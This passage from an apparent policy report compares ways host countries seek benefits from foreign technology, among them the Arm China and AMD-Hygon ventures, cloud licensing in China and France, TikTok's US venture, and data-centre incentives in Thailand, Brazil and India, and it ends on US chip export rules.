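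Wide access can also help with security. AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, says the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, an AI safety researcher quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, calls this overstated. He says a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

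Both sides have a good argument, but for different models. A phone app that recognises plant diseases gives an attacker almost nothing, so the case for sharing it is very strong. That reasoning has little bearing on whether a developer should give a foreign government its best model for finding software flaws. Chavez's argument that open models help a country cope with being cut off applies more widely, but a fallback model doesn't have to be the best in the world to keep essential services running.

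The timing of a transfer also matters. AISI treats the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. Requiring a developer to deliver its weights on release day could shorten that time if the weights leaked. Delivery six months later would give defenders time to prepare, but by then the host might be able to download an open-weight model that is just as good.

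## Joint ventures and licences for software and chip designs

Companies have already shared other valuable assets that, like model weights, a partner could copy in minutes. Arm and AMD have licensed processor designs to Chinese ventures, American cloud companies let Chinese and French firms run their software, and TikTok's Chinese owner has put the American app's data and algorithm under a new company owned mostly by local investors. Local owners gained profits, board seats and often control over customers' data. The licence determined what they could do with the technology, and most still needed the foreign supplier for the next version.

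### Arm China

Arm, a British company that Japan's SoftBank controls, earns most of its money by licensing processor designs. Other companies build the designs into their own chips and pay Arm a royalty on each chip. Almost every smartphone contains a chip that uses an Arm design.

In June 2018 Arm agreed to sell 51 per cent of its Chinese subsidiary, Arm China, for $775.2 million, which valued the subsidiary at about $1.5 billion. Arm had run its Chinese business without a local partner since opening a Shanghai office in 2002, according to The Wire China, so no ownership cap forced the sale. SoftBank said in *Establishment of Joint Venture for China Business at Subsidiary Arm* (2018) that a joint venture would expand Arm's opportunities in China. Arm already had most of that market, since by its own estimate about 95 per cent of the advanced chips designed in China in 2017 used its technology.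 But majority Chinese ownership often makes it easier to sell to state-owned companies, as The Wire China points out.

SoftBank withheld the buyers' names at their request. Hopu Investment, a Chinese private equity firm, led the group. The Taipei Times (2020) later named the Silk Road Fund, Temasek (Singapore's state investor) and China's sovereign wealth fund as members, so not all of the 51 per cent was Chinese money. SoftBank booked a gain of ¥161 billion (about $1.5 billion) on the deal (*Recognition of Gain Relating to Loss of Control over Subsidiaries*).

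Two years later the owners tried to dismiss Arm China's chief executive, Allen Wu. The board voted 7 to 1 against him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm China Pursues Rogue CEO in Court, Close to Ousting*. Wu was accused of running a private investment fund on the side that offered Arm China's customers cheaper chip designs if they invested in the fund's companies, according to ZDNet's *Arm's fired China JV CEO refuses to leave*, which cited the Financial Times.

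Arm named two interim successors, but Wu stayed, and Arm China announced on social media that he was still chairman and chief executive. He held the company's seal and registration papers and was its legal representative, the person Chinese law recognises as able to act for a company. Banks, courts and government offices rely on these formalities, so he could keep running the business against the board's wishes. He also posted security guards to keep outside executives off the premises.

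Hopu, a Chinese shareholder, also wanted Wu out, so this was not a fight between foreign and Chinese shareholders. According to figures Arm later published, SoftBank's side held about 48 per cent and Hopu about 35 per cent, or 83 per cent together. Wu held roughly 17 per cent through various companies.

The stand-off lasted nearly two years and made it harder for Arm to audit the venture's accounts, as it needed to do for its planned stock market listing (Ye, 2022). In March 2022 Arm moved its stake to another SoftBank company and kept an indirect interest of 4.8 per cent.

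The deadlock broke in April 2022, when the Shenzhen authorities registered a new legal representative for Arm China. SoftBank's *Arm China Majority Shareholders Announce the Company's Corporate Governance Issue Has Been Resolved* reported the registration and a unanimous board vote to appoint him and one other person as chief executives. The authorities also gave him a new seal and business licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced*. A week later, Arm China said Wu was still refusing to hand over his duties. He and companies he controls have since sued over how Arm China is run. According to Arm's annual report for the year to March 2025, trial courts had decided every completed case in Arm China's favour, though some decisions could still be appealed.

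A shareholder's votes take effect only to the extent that local officials are willing to act on them. This gives a host government influence over a local company even if the government owns no shares. A foreign AI developer with 49 per cent of a local venture, or even 83 per cent, would also face the risk that officials would not act on its votes.

If Arm had stopped licensing its designs to Arm China, it would have cut itself off from its Chinese customers, because the venture has exclusive rights to license much of Arm's technology to them. Arm China accounted for 24 per cent of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2023 and 17 per cent two years later. In the year to March 2026 the venture agreement brought Arm $791 million, or 16 per cent of its revenue, according to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). That was 18 per cent more than the year before, but Arm's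 other revenue had grown faster.

Chinese investors own most of Arm China, but the licence sharply limits what the venture can do with Arm's technology. Arm told investors in its 2025 report that Arm China may not develop microprocessor cores, the central part of what Arm sells, and needs Arm's consent to develop products derived from Arm's technology. It may develop other products, including ones that compete with Arm's. The venture employs local engineers, and Arm paid it $63 million in the latest year, mostly for staff. Neither company has published evidence of how much those engineers have learned.

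The foreign side has given up some protection too. Arm China holds important Arm designs and customer data on its own systems, and beyond the usual audits, Arm can't independently check how well Arm China protects them. Arm also relies on the venture's figures to work out what it is owed. In the past, the venture has paid late and Arm has had trouble getting accurate information from it, although Arm believes it has fixed the causes of the information problems.

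Local ownership also did not exempt the venture from export controls. Arm needs American and British export licences to supply its fastest designs, the Neoverse V series, to Chinese customers, and has instead offered them designs that fall below the legal threshold. Chinese chip companies have a partial alternative in RISC-V, a free and open standard for processors that no single supplier can withdraw. In 2023, The Wire China counted 11 Chinese members among the 21 in the top tier of the organisation behind RISC-V. The standard was then used mainly in simpler devices, so it was a poor substitute for Arm's designs in data centres.

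### AMD's processor designs

In 2016 the American chipmaker AMD agreed to license a design for x86 processors, the type in most personal computers and servers, through two joint ventures with a Chinese group called THATIC. AMD controlled the company that received the licence and the core technology, with a 51 per cent stake. The Chinese side controlled the other company, with 70 per cent. That company adapted the design for Chinese customers and sold the chips under the Hygon brand.

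AMD's licence fee was $293 million plus royalties. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* lists AMD's licensing revenue from the ventures as $88 million in 2016, $52 million in 2017, $86 million in 2018 and $60 million in the first quarter of 2019. The total is $286 million, so AMD had collected almost the whole fee before the American government intervened.

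AMD also licensed only one generation of its designs to the ventures. *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (Tom's Hardware, 2019) reports that its chief executive, Lisa Su, confirmed the company was not licensing any more. The ventures had the original Zen design, released in 2017, and AMD was about to sell processors based on Zen's successor.

On 24 June 2019 the US government put both ventures on its Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before supplying the named organisations with American technology. The official rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), named five Chinese organisations in all, including the supercomputer maker Sugon. Squire Patton Boggs' *US-EU Export Controls and Sanctions Alert* (2019) describes Sugon as the majority owner of Hygon, which the rule spells "Higon".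 The government objected to Sugon's work on the next generation of supercomputers.

AMD stopped transferring technology to the listed companies and denied a Wall Street Journal report that it had given China the "keys to the kingdom". It said it had briefed American agencies from 2015 onwards, none had objected, and the Commerce Department had confirmed that the technology was unrestricted. It also said it had added protections to stop anyone from reverse-engineering the design to develop future processors. So a supplier's government can clear a transfer and reverse its position three years later, when most of the technology has already been handed over.

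How much Hygon could do alone depended partly on whether it had the processor's register transfer level (RTL) code. This code describes the processor, and engineers can change it and then turn it into a physical layout. Someone with only the finished layout can make the chip but will struggle to improve it. Wccftech's *AMD THATIC Hit With U.S. Blacklist, No More Zen Cores For China* reported that AMD had not handed over the RTL, and called Hygon's product basically a rebranded AMD server chip with some custom parts.

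Hygon's later record suggests that account is incomplete. The company listed its shares in Shanghai in 2022, released further generations of processors that it says it developed from the licensed technology, and reported revenue of 9.2 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) for 2024. Either AMD transferred more than Wccftech thought, or Hygon's engineers worked out much of the technology themselves. The contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell which.

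Revenue is also an imperfect measure of skill, because Chinese state bodies have been under pressure to buy domestic chips. But Hygon survived without new designs from AMD, which is more than most local partners in this section could expect. It had a design to start from, engineers who worked on processors every day, and customers who would accept chips slower than AMD's latest. A country that received model weights would be in a similar position only if it also had similar engineers and customers.

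### American clouds in China and France

China regulates cloud computing as a telecoms service and has generally kept foreign companies from holding the necessary licence. Amazon and Microsoft entered the market by licensing their software to Chinese operators. Sinnet runs Amazon's cloud region in Beijing, NWCD runs the one in Ningxia, and a subsidiary of 21Vianet runs Microsoft's cloud services in China. These arrangements began long before 2024, when China started allowing full foreign ownership of some data-centre services in pilot areas.

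These are supply agreements rather than joint ventures. In 2017 Sinnet agreed to buy equipment from Amazon for up to 2 billion yuan (about $300 million). Amazon said at the time that Chinese law barred it from owning or operating some of the technology, but that it still owned the intellectual property in its services.

France set ownership limits for a different reason, to keep sensitive public data out of reach of the American authorities, who can legally demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a security qualification called SecNumCloud. Under the 2022 version, a provider must have its headquarters in the European Union, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24 per cent each or 39 per cent together.

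Two French companies offer American cloud software on these terms. The defence and technology group Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's software and has Google as a minority shareholder. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's software. S3NS obtained the qualification in December 2025, when Bleu was still working towards it.

| | Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in China | S3NS and Bleu in France |
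|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the local operator | To meet telecoms licensing rules | To keep data beyond the reach of non-EU law |
| Who runs the data centres | Chinese operators | French operators |
| Who owns the software | Amazon and Microsoft | Google and Microsoft |
| Who writes the updates | Amazon and Microsoft | Google and Microsoft |
| Public plan for a cut-off | None that names a right to the source code | A duty to stay operational, and a backup of Microsoft's code |

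In these arrangements, "keys" can mean administrators' credentials, which let someone operate the service, or encryption keys, which let someone read the customer's data. In both countries the local operator controls the administrators' credentials. According to Microsoft's documents for China, its engineers can access the systems only when 21Vianet allows it, for a limited time and under supervision. Customers in either country can manage their own encryption keys, although the software that handles the keys may come from the American supplier.

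A local operator with the keys can keep a foreign company from reading files or switching off a server, but it can't rewrite the software without the source code, the version of a program that engineers can read and change. The suppliers have kept that code. Microsoft opened a centre in Beijing in 2016 where officials could inspect code for hidden weaknesses, but they read it under supervision and did not get a copy to work on.

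If updates stopped, the services would probably keep running at first, because the software already runs on local machines. Over time, attackers would find flaws that nobody could properly repair, new hardware might not work with the old software, and customers would leave for competitors with newer features. How long a service lasted would depend on how much of the software the local engineers understood.

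The French rules deal with this danger more directly than the Chinese agreements appear to. SecNumCloud requires the provider to be able to keep its service running with its own skills or an alternative supplier. S3NS also checks Google's updates in isolation before installing them, so French engineers have a chance to notice what an update changes before it reaches the live service. But Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, conceded in January 2026 that services built on American software are more exposed to a cut-off than others. He added that no European provider controls every part of its technology, so a purely European cloud would reduce the problem without removing it.

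Microsoft went further in April 2025, when it promised to keep backup copies of its source code in Switzerland and to give its European partners the legal right to use them if a court ever forced it to suspend service. This comes closer than anything else in these cloud deals to handing over the technology, but the partners would get the code only in an emergency, and would then have to maintain an enormous program they had not developed. The promise would be far more useful if the partners regularly practised working with the code.

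The French ownership cap created legal separation from the US government through a few clear percentage limits that an auditor can check. It was never likely to help Thales learn how to write Google's software. A health ministry that mainly fears foreign access to patient records could reasonably copy the rule, but a ministry that wants a domestic cloud industry would need something else.

### TikTok's American venture

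The United States used the threat of a ban to demand similar terms from a Chinese company. A law passed in April 2024 required ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to give up control of the app in the United States or lose access to American app stores and hosting. ByteDance had a lot to lose because TikTok had about 170 million American users. The government postponed enforcement several times while the parties negotiated.

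The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15 per cent of a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent at which the law would treat the company as foreign-controlled. Other investors, many of them existing ByteDance shareholders, took the rest. At least four of the venture's seven directors are American.

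The American side asked for much more than shares. The venture is responsible for protecting American users' data, moderating content and reviewing the source code. It uses the data to retrain the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each person sees, and stores both the data and the algorithm in Oracle's cloud.

Retraining changes what such a system has learned, for example which videos tend to hold a viewer's attention, but it doesn't by itself replace the program that does the learning. New training and an outside check of the code could reassure someone worried that Beijing had tuned the feed. The published terms leave unclear who designs the next version, which matters to someone who wants an American company to be able to build a better algorithm.

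China had a say because it has restricted exports of recommendation algorithms since 2020. A Chinese official said in September 2025 that the two governments had agreed on licensing the algorithm, which suggests that ByteDance still owns it. The 2024 law forbids cooperation with the former owner in running the algorithm, so critics in Congress asked whether a licence would comply with the law. President Trump had already declared by executive order that the planned deal met the law's requirements. The venture depends on ByteDance if ByteDance supplies improvements, but without them the American app may gradually diverge from the one the rest of the world uses.

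ByteDance also kept some of the most profitable work. Its own American companies still handle advertising, online shopping and marketing, as well as the links between the American app and the global one. The local majority owns the operations that worried security officials but apparently much less of the profitable work.

Few host countries have a market that large and a law ready to close it, so few could get even this much.

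### What national AI deals provide

Since 2025, governments have been signing agreements directly with AI developers. OpenAI started its OpenAI for Countries programme in May of that year, and Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* divides the programme's deals into three groups. Some provide enough computing power to train models and serve a whole region. Others provide a smaller amount for particular uses, such as public services. The rest mainly adapt existing software to local needs.

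The announced plans put different companies in charge of the hardware:

- **United Arab Emirates.** The Emirati company G42 builds a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. G42 also hopes to train models of its own.
- **Norway.** The 2025 plan gave a joint venture of the Norwegian group Aker and the British company Nscale ownership of the data centre, with OpenAI as a customer.
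- **United Kingdom.** Leicht put the planned capacity at the equivalent of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, for specific purposes in the public sector.
- **Germany.** SAP, the German software company, offers OpenAI's models to public bodies through its subsidiary Delos Cloud, which itself runs on Microsoft's technology.
- **Argentina.** OpenAI and a local energy company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent for a data centre of up to 500 megawatts.

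According to the public announcements, these deals offer buildings, chips, local data storage and access to models. None of the announcements promises to give the government the weights of a closed OpenAI model, though the full contracts are private and could include such a promise. OpenAI does publish the weights of its gpt-oss models, which a country can download without signing anything.

To serve users from a cluster in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to load its model weights onto machines there. As long as OpenAI and its partner operate those machines, they decide who can access the weights, so the host doesn't gain control of them. Similarly, local investors in Norway could own half the data centre and still have no rights in the models running inside it.

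Leicht doubts that such projects are truly sovereign, because they need at least maintenance and a continuing supply of models. He also notes that developers gain from making it hard to switch. A contract might require the buyer to use only the developer's models, or the developer might supply chips that run its own models especially well. A government cannot easily abandon a data centre it has paid for, so it should settle before construction whether it may run other companies' models there. Granting that right would lose the developer some future business but would not reveal its secrets, and the host could turn to an open-weight model if access ended.

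In the German deal, SAP can keep the data in Germany and run the service with German staff, but it depends on Microsoft for the cloud software and on OpenAI for the model. An American order to either company could interrupt updates. Local control still has value for privacy, but it doesn't extend to the cloud software or the model.

Other arrangements bring the weights closer to the customer. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but that laboratory belongs to the US government, not a foreign one. Google sells a version of Gemini for machines with no internet connection, and it has named Singaporean government agencies among the customers for this kind of local installation. The chips can keep the weights encrypted while the model runs, so the customer can host the hardware without being able to copy the weights.

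For a hospital or a ministry, a sealed model of this kind addresses much of what worries host countries about remote access. Google cannot switch off a model on a fully disconnected machine or read the questions users ask it. The customer still needs Google for repairs and new versions. But Google can agree to this arrangement without giving away its weights, and it did not require a Singaporean shareholder to own 51 per cent of a company.

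## Conditions host countries attach to AI data centres

Governments that want AI data centres mostly let foreigners own them, and offer tax breaks with other conditions attached. In 2026 Thailand tied its tax break to training, Brazil asked for computing capacity and research money, and India required foreign cloud companies to sell to Indians through a local reseller.

### Thailand's training rule

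Foreigners can wholly own a data centre that the Thailand Board of Investment promotes. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the data centre can also be exempt from corporate income tax for eight years if the Board classes it as highly efficient, and for five years otherwise. The tax saved cannot exceed the value of the investment.

On 6 February 2026 the Board made this exemption depend on two plans, which Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Ties Data Center Tax Breaks to Workforce and Supply Chain Development* (2026) describes. The plan for developing people must include:

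- training in the design, construction and operation of data centres, for students and for people who already work in energy or building
- joint curricula with Thai universities and technical institutes
- research with Thai partners, on subjects such as AI and data-centre hardware
- training for small Thai companies in electrical systems and IT services

Under its plan for local suppliers, the company must pass on knowledge in areas such as cooling, security and power management. It must also use Thai-made equipment or hire specialist Thai firms.

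The main test is whether courses and joint curricula reach at least ten times as many people as the project employs. These programmes must run for as long as the tax exemption lasts. A company that falls short must also carry out research or train small businesses throughout that period.

A site with 60 employees would need to train 600 people, or 75 a year over eight years. At $5,000 each, the training would cost $3 million. Kaohoon International's *Thailand Draws Over 1 Trillion Baht in 1Q26 Investment* reports 48 applications for Thai digital projects in the first quarter of 2026, worth $27.3 billion in all, or about $570 million each. If the site were worth that average amount and earned a taxable profit of 10 per cent of it each year, the exemption from Thailand's 20 per cent tax would save it about $91 million over eight years.

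A very large multinational might save only about a quarter as much, because Thailand now applies a 15 per cent minimum tax to such groups. Even then, the training would cost the company far less than it saved in tax, so Thailand could probably ask for more.

The formula also depends on staff numbers, although most of a data centre's value is in its machines. A factory with 600 workers would owe 6,000 trainees under the same rule. If the data centre automated some of its work and cut its staff from 60 to 40, it would owe 200 fewer trainees.

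The Board checks compliance twice. Before a company uses the exemption, it must show binding commitments, such as an agreement with a university. When the project is fully running, the Board compares the plans with the company's accounts and with letters from its partners. Much of the training would still be to come then, so the Board would need further checks to see whether anyone attended in the seventh year. The test that Tilleke & Gibbins describes also counts participants rather than hours, exam results or later jobs, so a company might fill its quota with short courses.

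### What the trainees learn

Most of the 600 trainees would learn to build or run the facility. Under the rule, trainees include vocational students and energy and building staff, and the courses cover design, construction and operations. University computing students can also take part, but courses on running a data centre will not teach them to train a model.

The research duty comes closest to AI development, but companies can easily limit how much research they do. A company that reaches 600 trainees can stop its research before the exemption period ends, and one that misses the target can train small businesses instead. A foreign company could therefore comply without any Thai engineer spending years on AI research.

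Thailand still needs technicians, and people who can keep high-voltage equipment and cooling systems running are also useful in factories and hospitals. But a site with 60 jobs can employ at most a tenth of its 600 trainees at one time. Building more sites doesn't change that ratio, so most trainees will have to find work elsewhere.

Thais may learn more from another condition, though it would reach fewer of them. Under criteria that the Board tightened in late 2025, Thais must fill at least half of the management and specialist posts within three years, according to The Nation Thailand's *India’s 20-year 0% data centre tax cut will not dent Thai investment*. If 20 of the 60 jobs were such posts, ten Thais would make daily decisions about the site and build up tacit know-how. They would still learn mostly about power, networks and servers, unless the company also moved some of its AI development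 to Thailand.

The Board plans to screen projects more strictly under guidelines from a new government committee on data centres. Thairath reports that the Board is studying career paths for Thais into management and key technical roles, training centres, and the transfer of technology to Thai operators. If the Board required those career paths, it could check who held which job, which would be more informative than checking who attended training.

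### Brazil's reserved capacity

Brazil's scheme, Redata, sets aside some of the data centres' computing capacity. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed it into law on 15 September 2026, after an earlier version lapsed without a vote in Congress. *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil*, the official summary from Brazil's lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados, says the law suspends several federal taxes on equipment for approved data centres. The suspended taxes can fall to zero once the company meets the conditions.

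This order of events helps the government enforce the deal, because the company gets its full reward only after meeting its obligations, as was reportedly the case for foreign train makers in China. The law also provides for sanctions, according to Senado Notícias' *Lei de incentivo à instalação de data centers é sancionada* (2026).

The company must supply the domestic market with at least 10 per cent of the processing and storage that it installs with the tax break. It can also meet the quota by supplying research institutions or public bodies. *Redata* (2026), by the Brazilian law firm BMA, adds that the company may not export the reserved share or use it itself, even if domestic demand is lacking.

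In a data centre with 10,000 equally powerful chips, the quota would be 1,000 chips. These would cost $30 million to $40 million at the World Bank's price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The chips could run about fifteen copies of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, at the size its developer recommends for regular service. Brazilian researchers could also use them to train their own smaller models.

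Brazilian users may be unable to afford the computing, since the conditions that BMA lists do not set a price. A university would gain little from a right to rent chips at the same price as a bank. The quota may also change nothing for a cloud company that already sells more than a tenth of its capacity to Brazilians. It most affects companies that plan to export nearly all their computing or use it to train their own models.

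Every participant must spend an amount equal to 2 per cent of the value of the equipment it buys with the tax break on research and development in Brazil. A company that spends another 10 per cent of that value is exempt from the quota and no longer has to reserve capacity. For a site that buys $400 million of equipment, the basic research duty is $8 million and the exemption costs another $40 million. Paying for the exemption makes sense only if keeping the reserved tenth is worth more than $40 million to the company.

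Brazil ties the research duty to equipment rather than staff, so the duty grows with the size of the investment. The company must work with partners such as research institutes, universities or public technology funds, so it can't relabel its own engineers' routine work as research. At least 40 per cent of the research money must support projects in the country's North, Northeast and Centre-West. A data centre built in one of those regions has a lower quota of 8 per cent and a lower research duty of 1.6 per cent.

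None of this has taken effect yet. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's data center tax break is stuck in Brasília* (2026) found on 24 November that no data centre could use Redata because the government had not issued the decree to start it. Ministries were arguing over which energy sources should qualify, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Discussão sobre gás natural atrasa benefícios fiscais para data centers* (2026).

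The delay leaves investors less time to use the most valuable tax suspensions, which end on 31 December 2026, when a wider tax reform takes effect. Relief from import duty can continue for five years, according to the law firm Machado Meyer, but only for equipment on government lists. BMA adds that the equipment must have no Brazilian equivalent. Unless the government extends the other benefits, Brazil will have much less to offer in return for the same quota and research spending. Slow rules could also deter investors who want to start early.

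### India's local reseller

India's offer to foreign cloud companies lasts much longer. Until 31 March 2047, they will pay no Indian tax on income from serving customers abroad through approved Indian data centres, according to KPMG (2026). Parliament enacted the exemption in the Finance Act 2026. The government must name each eligible company in an official notice, according to International Tax Review's *Rewiring digital nexus*. The company may not own or operate any part of the data centre, and it must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller.

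The ban on owning the data centre is much weaker than a requirement for a local owner, because a foreign group can put the data centre in an Indian subsidiary. India also has a tax rule that covers this arrangement. When the foreign cloud company and the Indian data-centre company belong to the same group, the tax authorities will accept the Indian company's price if it charges its costs plus 15 per cent.

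Suppose the subsidiary spends $100 million a year to run the site and charges its foreign affiliate $115 million. India taxes the subsidiary's $15 million profit at about 25 per cent, which brings in just under $4 million. India does not tax the affiliate's profits from customers outside India, however large they are.

India's Press Information Bureau says the reseller keeps domestic sales taxable in India. How much tax the reseller pays depends on its profit margin. If it buys cloud services for $90 and sells them for $100, its taxable profit is $10 minus staff and other costs. The reseller may need only salespeople and accountants, so it is more useful for collecting tax than for acquiring technology. None of these conditions requires anyone to train Indian engineers or reserve chips for them.

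A company that dislikes Thailand's training duties could therefore go to India, although the Thai Board of Investment says it doesn't expect India's offer to reduce investment in Thailand. Early figures are consistent with that view. The total value of investment applications in Thailand, across all industries, was about 2.4 times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and data centres and cloud services made up much of it. But companies had probably planned many of these projects before either country announced its new terms, and some will never be built.

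### Four instruments side by side

Conditions on shares, reserved capacity, training and research give a host country different benefits, and companies evade them in different ways. The table lists ways officials could measure compliance, including some that the Thai and Brazilian rules do not use.

| Instrument | What the country gains | How officials can measure compliance | How a company can evade it |
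|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Dividends and votes for local owners | Share registers, voting rights and the source of shareholders' money | Nominees, local shares with few votes, or fees that move profit abroad |
| Reserved capacity | Computing for local users | Chip-hours supplied, type of chip, price and customer | High prices, old chips, inconvenient hours or sales to its own affiliates |
| Training | People with new skills | Hours taught, exam results and jobs a year later | Short courses, or counting the same person several times |
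| Research duties | Money for laboratories and perhaps shared experience | Audited spending and reports from independent partners | Relabelled routine work, inflated costs or projects that teach little |

Fees paid to a foreign partner can take away most of the value of a large local shareholding, and an official who checks only the share register would miss them. If a local data-centre company takes in $100 million and pays its foreign partner $90 million for software, management and the use of a brand, it has $10 million left before other costs. Local owners with 51 per cent of the shares would get at most $5.1 million.

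Reserved capacity is easier to verify because data centres already record how much computing each customer uses. But the rule has to define that capacity carefully, since 10 per cent of total storage is worth much less to an AI researcher than 10 per cent of the newest chips. A strict quota would cover each type of chip separately, set a maximum price and exclude the operator's affiliates. It would also need to comply with any American export licence that limits who may use the chips.

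Computing capacity and research money are more useful together than separately to a country that wants to develop AI. Researchers need chips to run large experiments, and without researchers the chips may stand idle or go to routine business use. Brazil's default terms require both capacity and research money. Its buy-out replaces guaranteed access to chips with more money, which makes sense if researchers can rent chips elsewhere but is risky when chips are scarce.

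Training suits a country better if it mainly needs people to run its infrastructure, while shares suit a government that wants income or a say in management.

### Whether data laws attract data centres

Some governments hope to attract data centres by making it harder to send personal data abroad. A bank that can't easily store its customers' records in another country may pay for storage at home.

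Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, tested this idea with data from 158 countries between 2010 and 2024. They used a language model to rate each country's law from 0 (no restriction) to 6 (official approval required for every transfer). A human reviewer independently rated 20 of the laws and agreed with the model on all of them. By 2024, 71 countries had laws at level 4 or above, at least as strict as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

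The researchers then compared how the number of data centres changed after a country adopted such a law with the change in countries that had not adopted one. The results varied by type of country:

- **All countries:** about 0.7 extra data centres a year, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 1.2 to a gain of about 2.6. The study therefore found no clear average effect.
- **Countries whose industries sell mostly to consumers:** about 1.3 extra a year, or one-third more than before. These industries probably handle more personal data.
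- **Countries with above-median GDP:** about one extra a year, though the evidence is weaker.
- **Countries with below-median GDP:** almost no change. The estimate is precise enough to make a gain of more than one data centre every eleven years unlikely.

Two checks support the claim that the laws caused the increase in consumer-facing countries. Openings had not been rising faster there before the laws passed. Openings of cryptocurrency-mining data centres, which personal-data laws do not affect, did not increase afterwards, so general subsidies for data centres are an unlikely explanation.

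The finding for consumer-facing countries still needs some caution, because it was the only clear result among several ways of dividing the sample. The database may also miss small local operators, so poorer countries could have gained modest facilities that the study did not count.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta divided countries into two groups by total GDP, not by income per person, though they sometimes call the groups richer and poorer. India and Thailand are in the upper group because their economies are large. A country with a small home market should expect little from a data law, whatever its citizens earn.

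The study counts sites, so it can't show who owns them, how many AI chips they contain or whether local engineers learn anything there. It also doesn't test training duties or capacity quotas, which add to the cost of a site, whereas a data law gives companies a reason to build one. Data laws may still hurt local businesses. In the researchers' model, stricter rules can make computing more expensive, so companies use less of it overall while building more data centres at home.

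### Power, water and the return to the host

Critics of these schemes say a host supplies the electricity, water and land while most of the profit goes abroad. The objection is strongest where the host also gives up tax revenue. A foreign-owned site with 60 employees has a small payroll, so after construction ends the host's main return may be electricity sales and whatever the conditions bring.

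MLex's *Brazil approves data center bill with tax incentives for foreign firms* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the law's environmental safeguards are too vague. The critics worry particularly about land where Indigenous peoples, communities descended from escaped slaves and other traditional communities live. The energy rules support the complaint of vagueness, because the law requires data centres to meet all their demand from "renewable or low-emission" sources, but senators removed the definition of "low-emission" during the final debate. The energy minister wants natural gas to qualify.

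The water limit is much clearer. A data centre may use no more than 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A site that draws a steady 100 megawatts could use up to 120,000 litres a day, about as much as 800 people using 150 litres each. In a month, it would use as much electricity as 400,000 homes using 180 kilowatt-hours each. If the site obeys the limit, its demand for power is a much bigger concern than its direct water use, though some power stations need water too.

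Brazil's official energy planners and grid operators expect data centres to need 5.6 gigawatts by 2030 and 20 gigawatts within ten years, according to BMA, and the planners think Redata will bring that demand forward. A contract with an existing wind farm adds no supply, so the farm's previous customers have to buy power elsewhere, possibly from a gas plant. Requiring data centres to pay for new generation and grid connections would protect other customers better.

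Brasscom, which represents technology companies in Brazil, argues in its *Carta Aberta ReData* (2026) that Redata is more than a tax cut because it imposes duties on sustainability, water, domestic capacity and research. That is a fair description of the law, but the value of these duties will depend on the missing decree and on whether the capacity quota requires anything that companies would not have done anyway.

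Brasscom also argues that more computing in Brazil would strengthen the country's sovereignty over its infrastructure and data. Brazilian inspectors can enter a local site, and a court can order a company to preserve the machines there. But an American operator may still have to follow US government orders. Brazil would be better protected if a Brazilian operator ran the reserved tenth of capacity and had the right to keep it running during a dispute, but Redata's capacity quota does not require that.

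## Conditions set by the suppliers of chips and models

A host country can bargain only over chips and models that a supplier is willing to provide. The United States government decides which foreign companies may receive the most advanced American chips, partly based on who owns them, and at least one leading AI developer also checks who owns its customers. Both want to keep the technology away from rivals, and the government also wants American companies to win foreign markets. Unlike China's old rules for carmakers, these ownership tests aren't meant to pass on know-how, but they can still conflict with a host's 51 per cent ownership rule.

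### The headquarters test

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company with its headquarters in China, wherever the company operates. The same applies to a subsidiary whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters there. A Bangkok data centre that belongs to a Chinese group therefore counts as Chinese. (The test also covers Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, but China matters most here.)

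This older test still applies, according to official guidance of 31 May 2026 described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Some exporters had wondered whether it lapsed in May 2025, when the government announced that it would not enforce a later and much broader set of chip rules. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, advises exporters to find out who ultimately owns each customer.

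Chinese companies could still rent the chips they were unable to buy. American officials had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. For example, a Chinese developer that could not get a licence for a thousand chips in Malaysia could rent that many from a Malaysian company.

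A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies large amounts of computing to companies with Chinese parents. The Bureau also requires a licence for all advanced chips going to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Brazil, because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that they will end up elsewhere. That second requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files certain reports.

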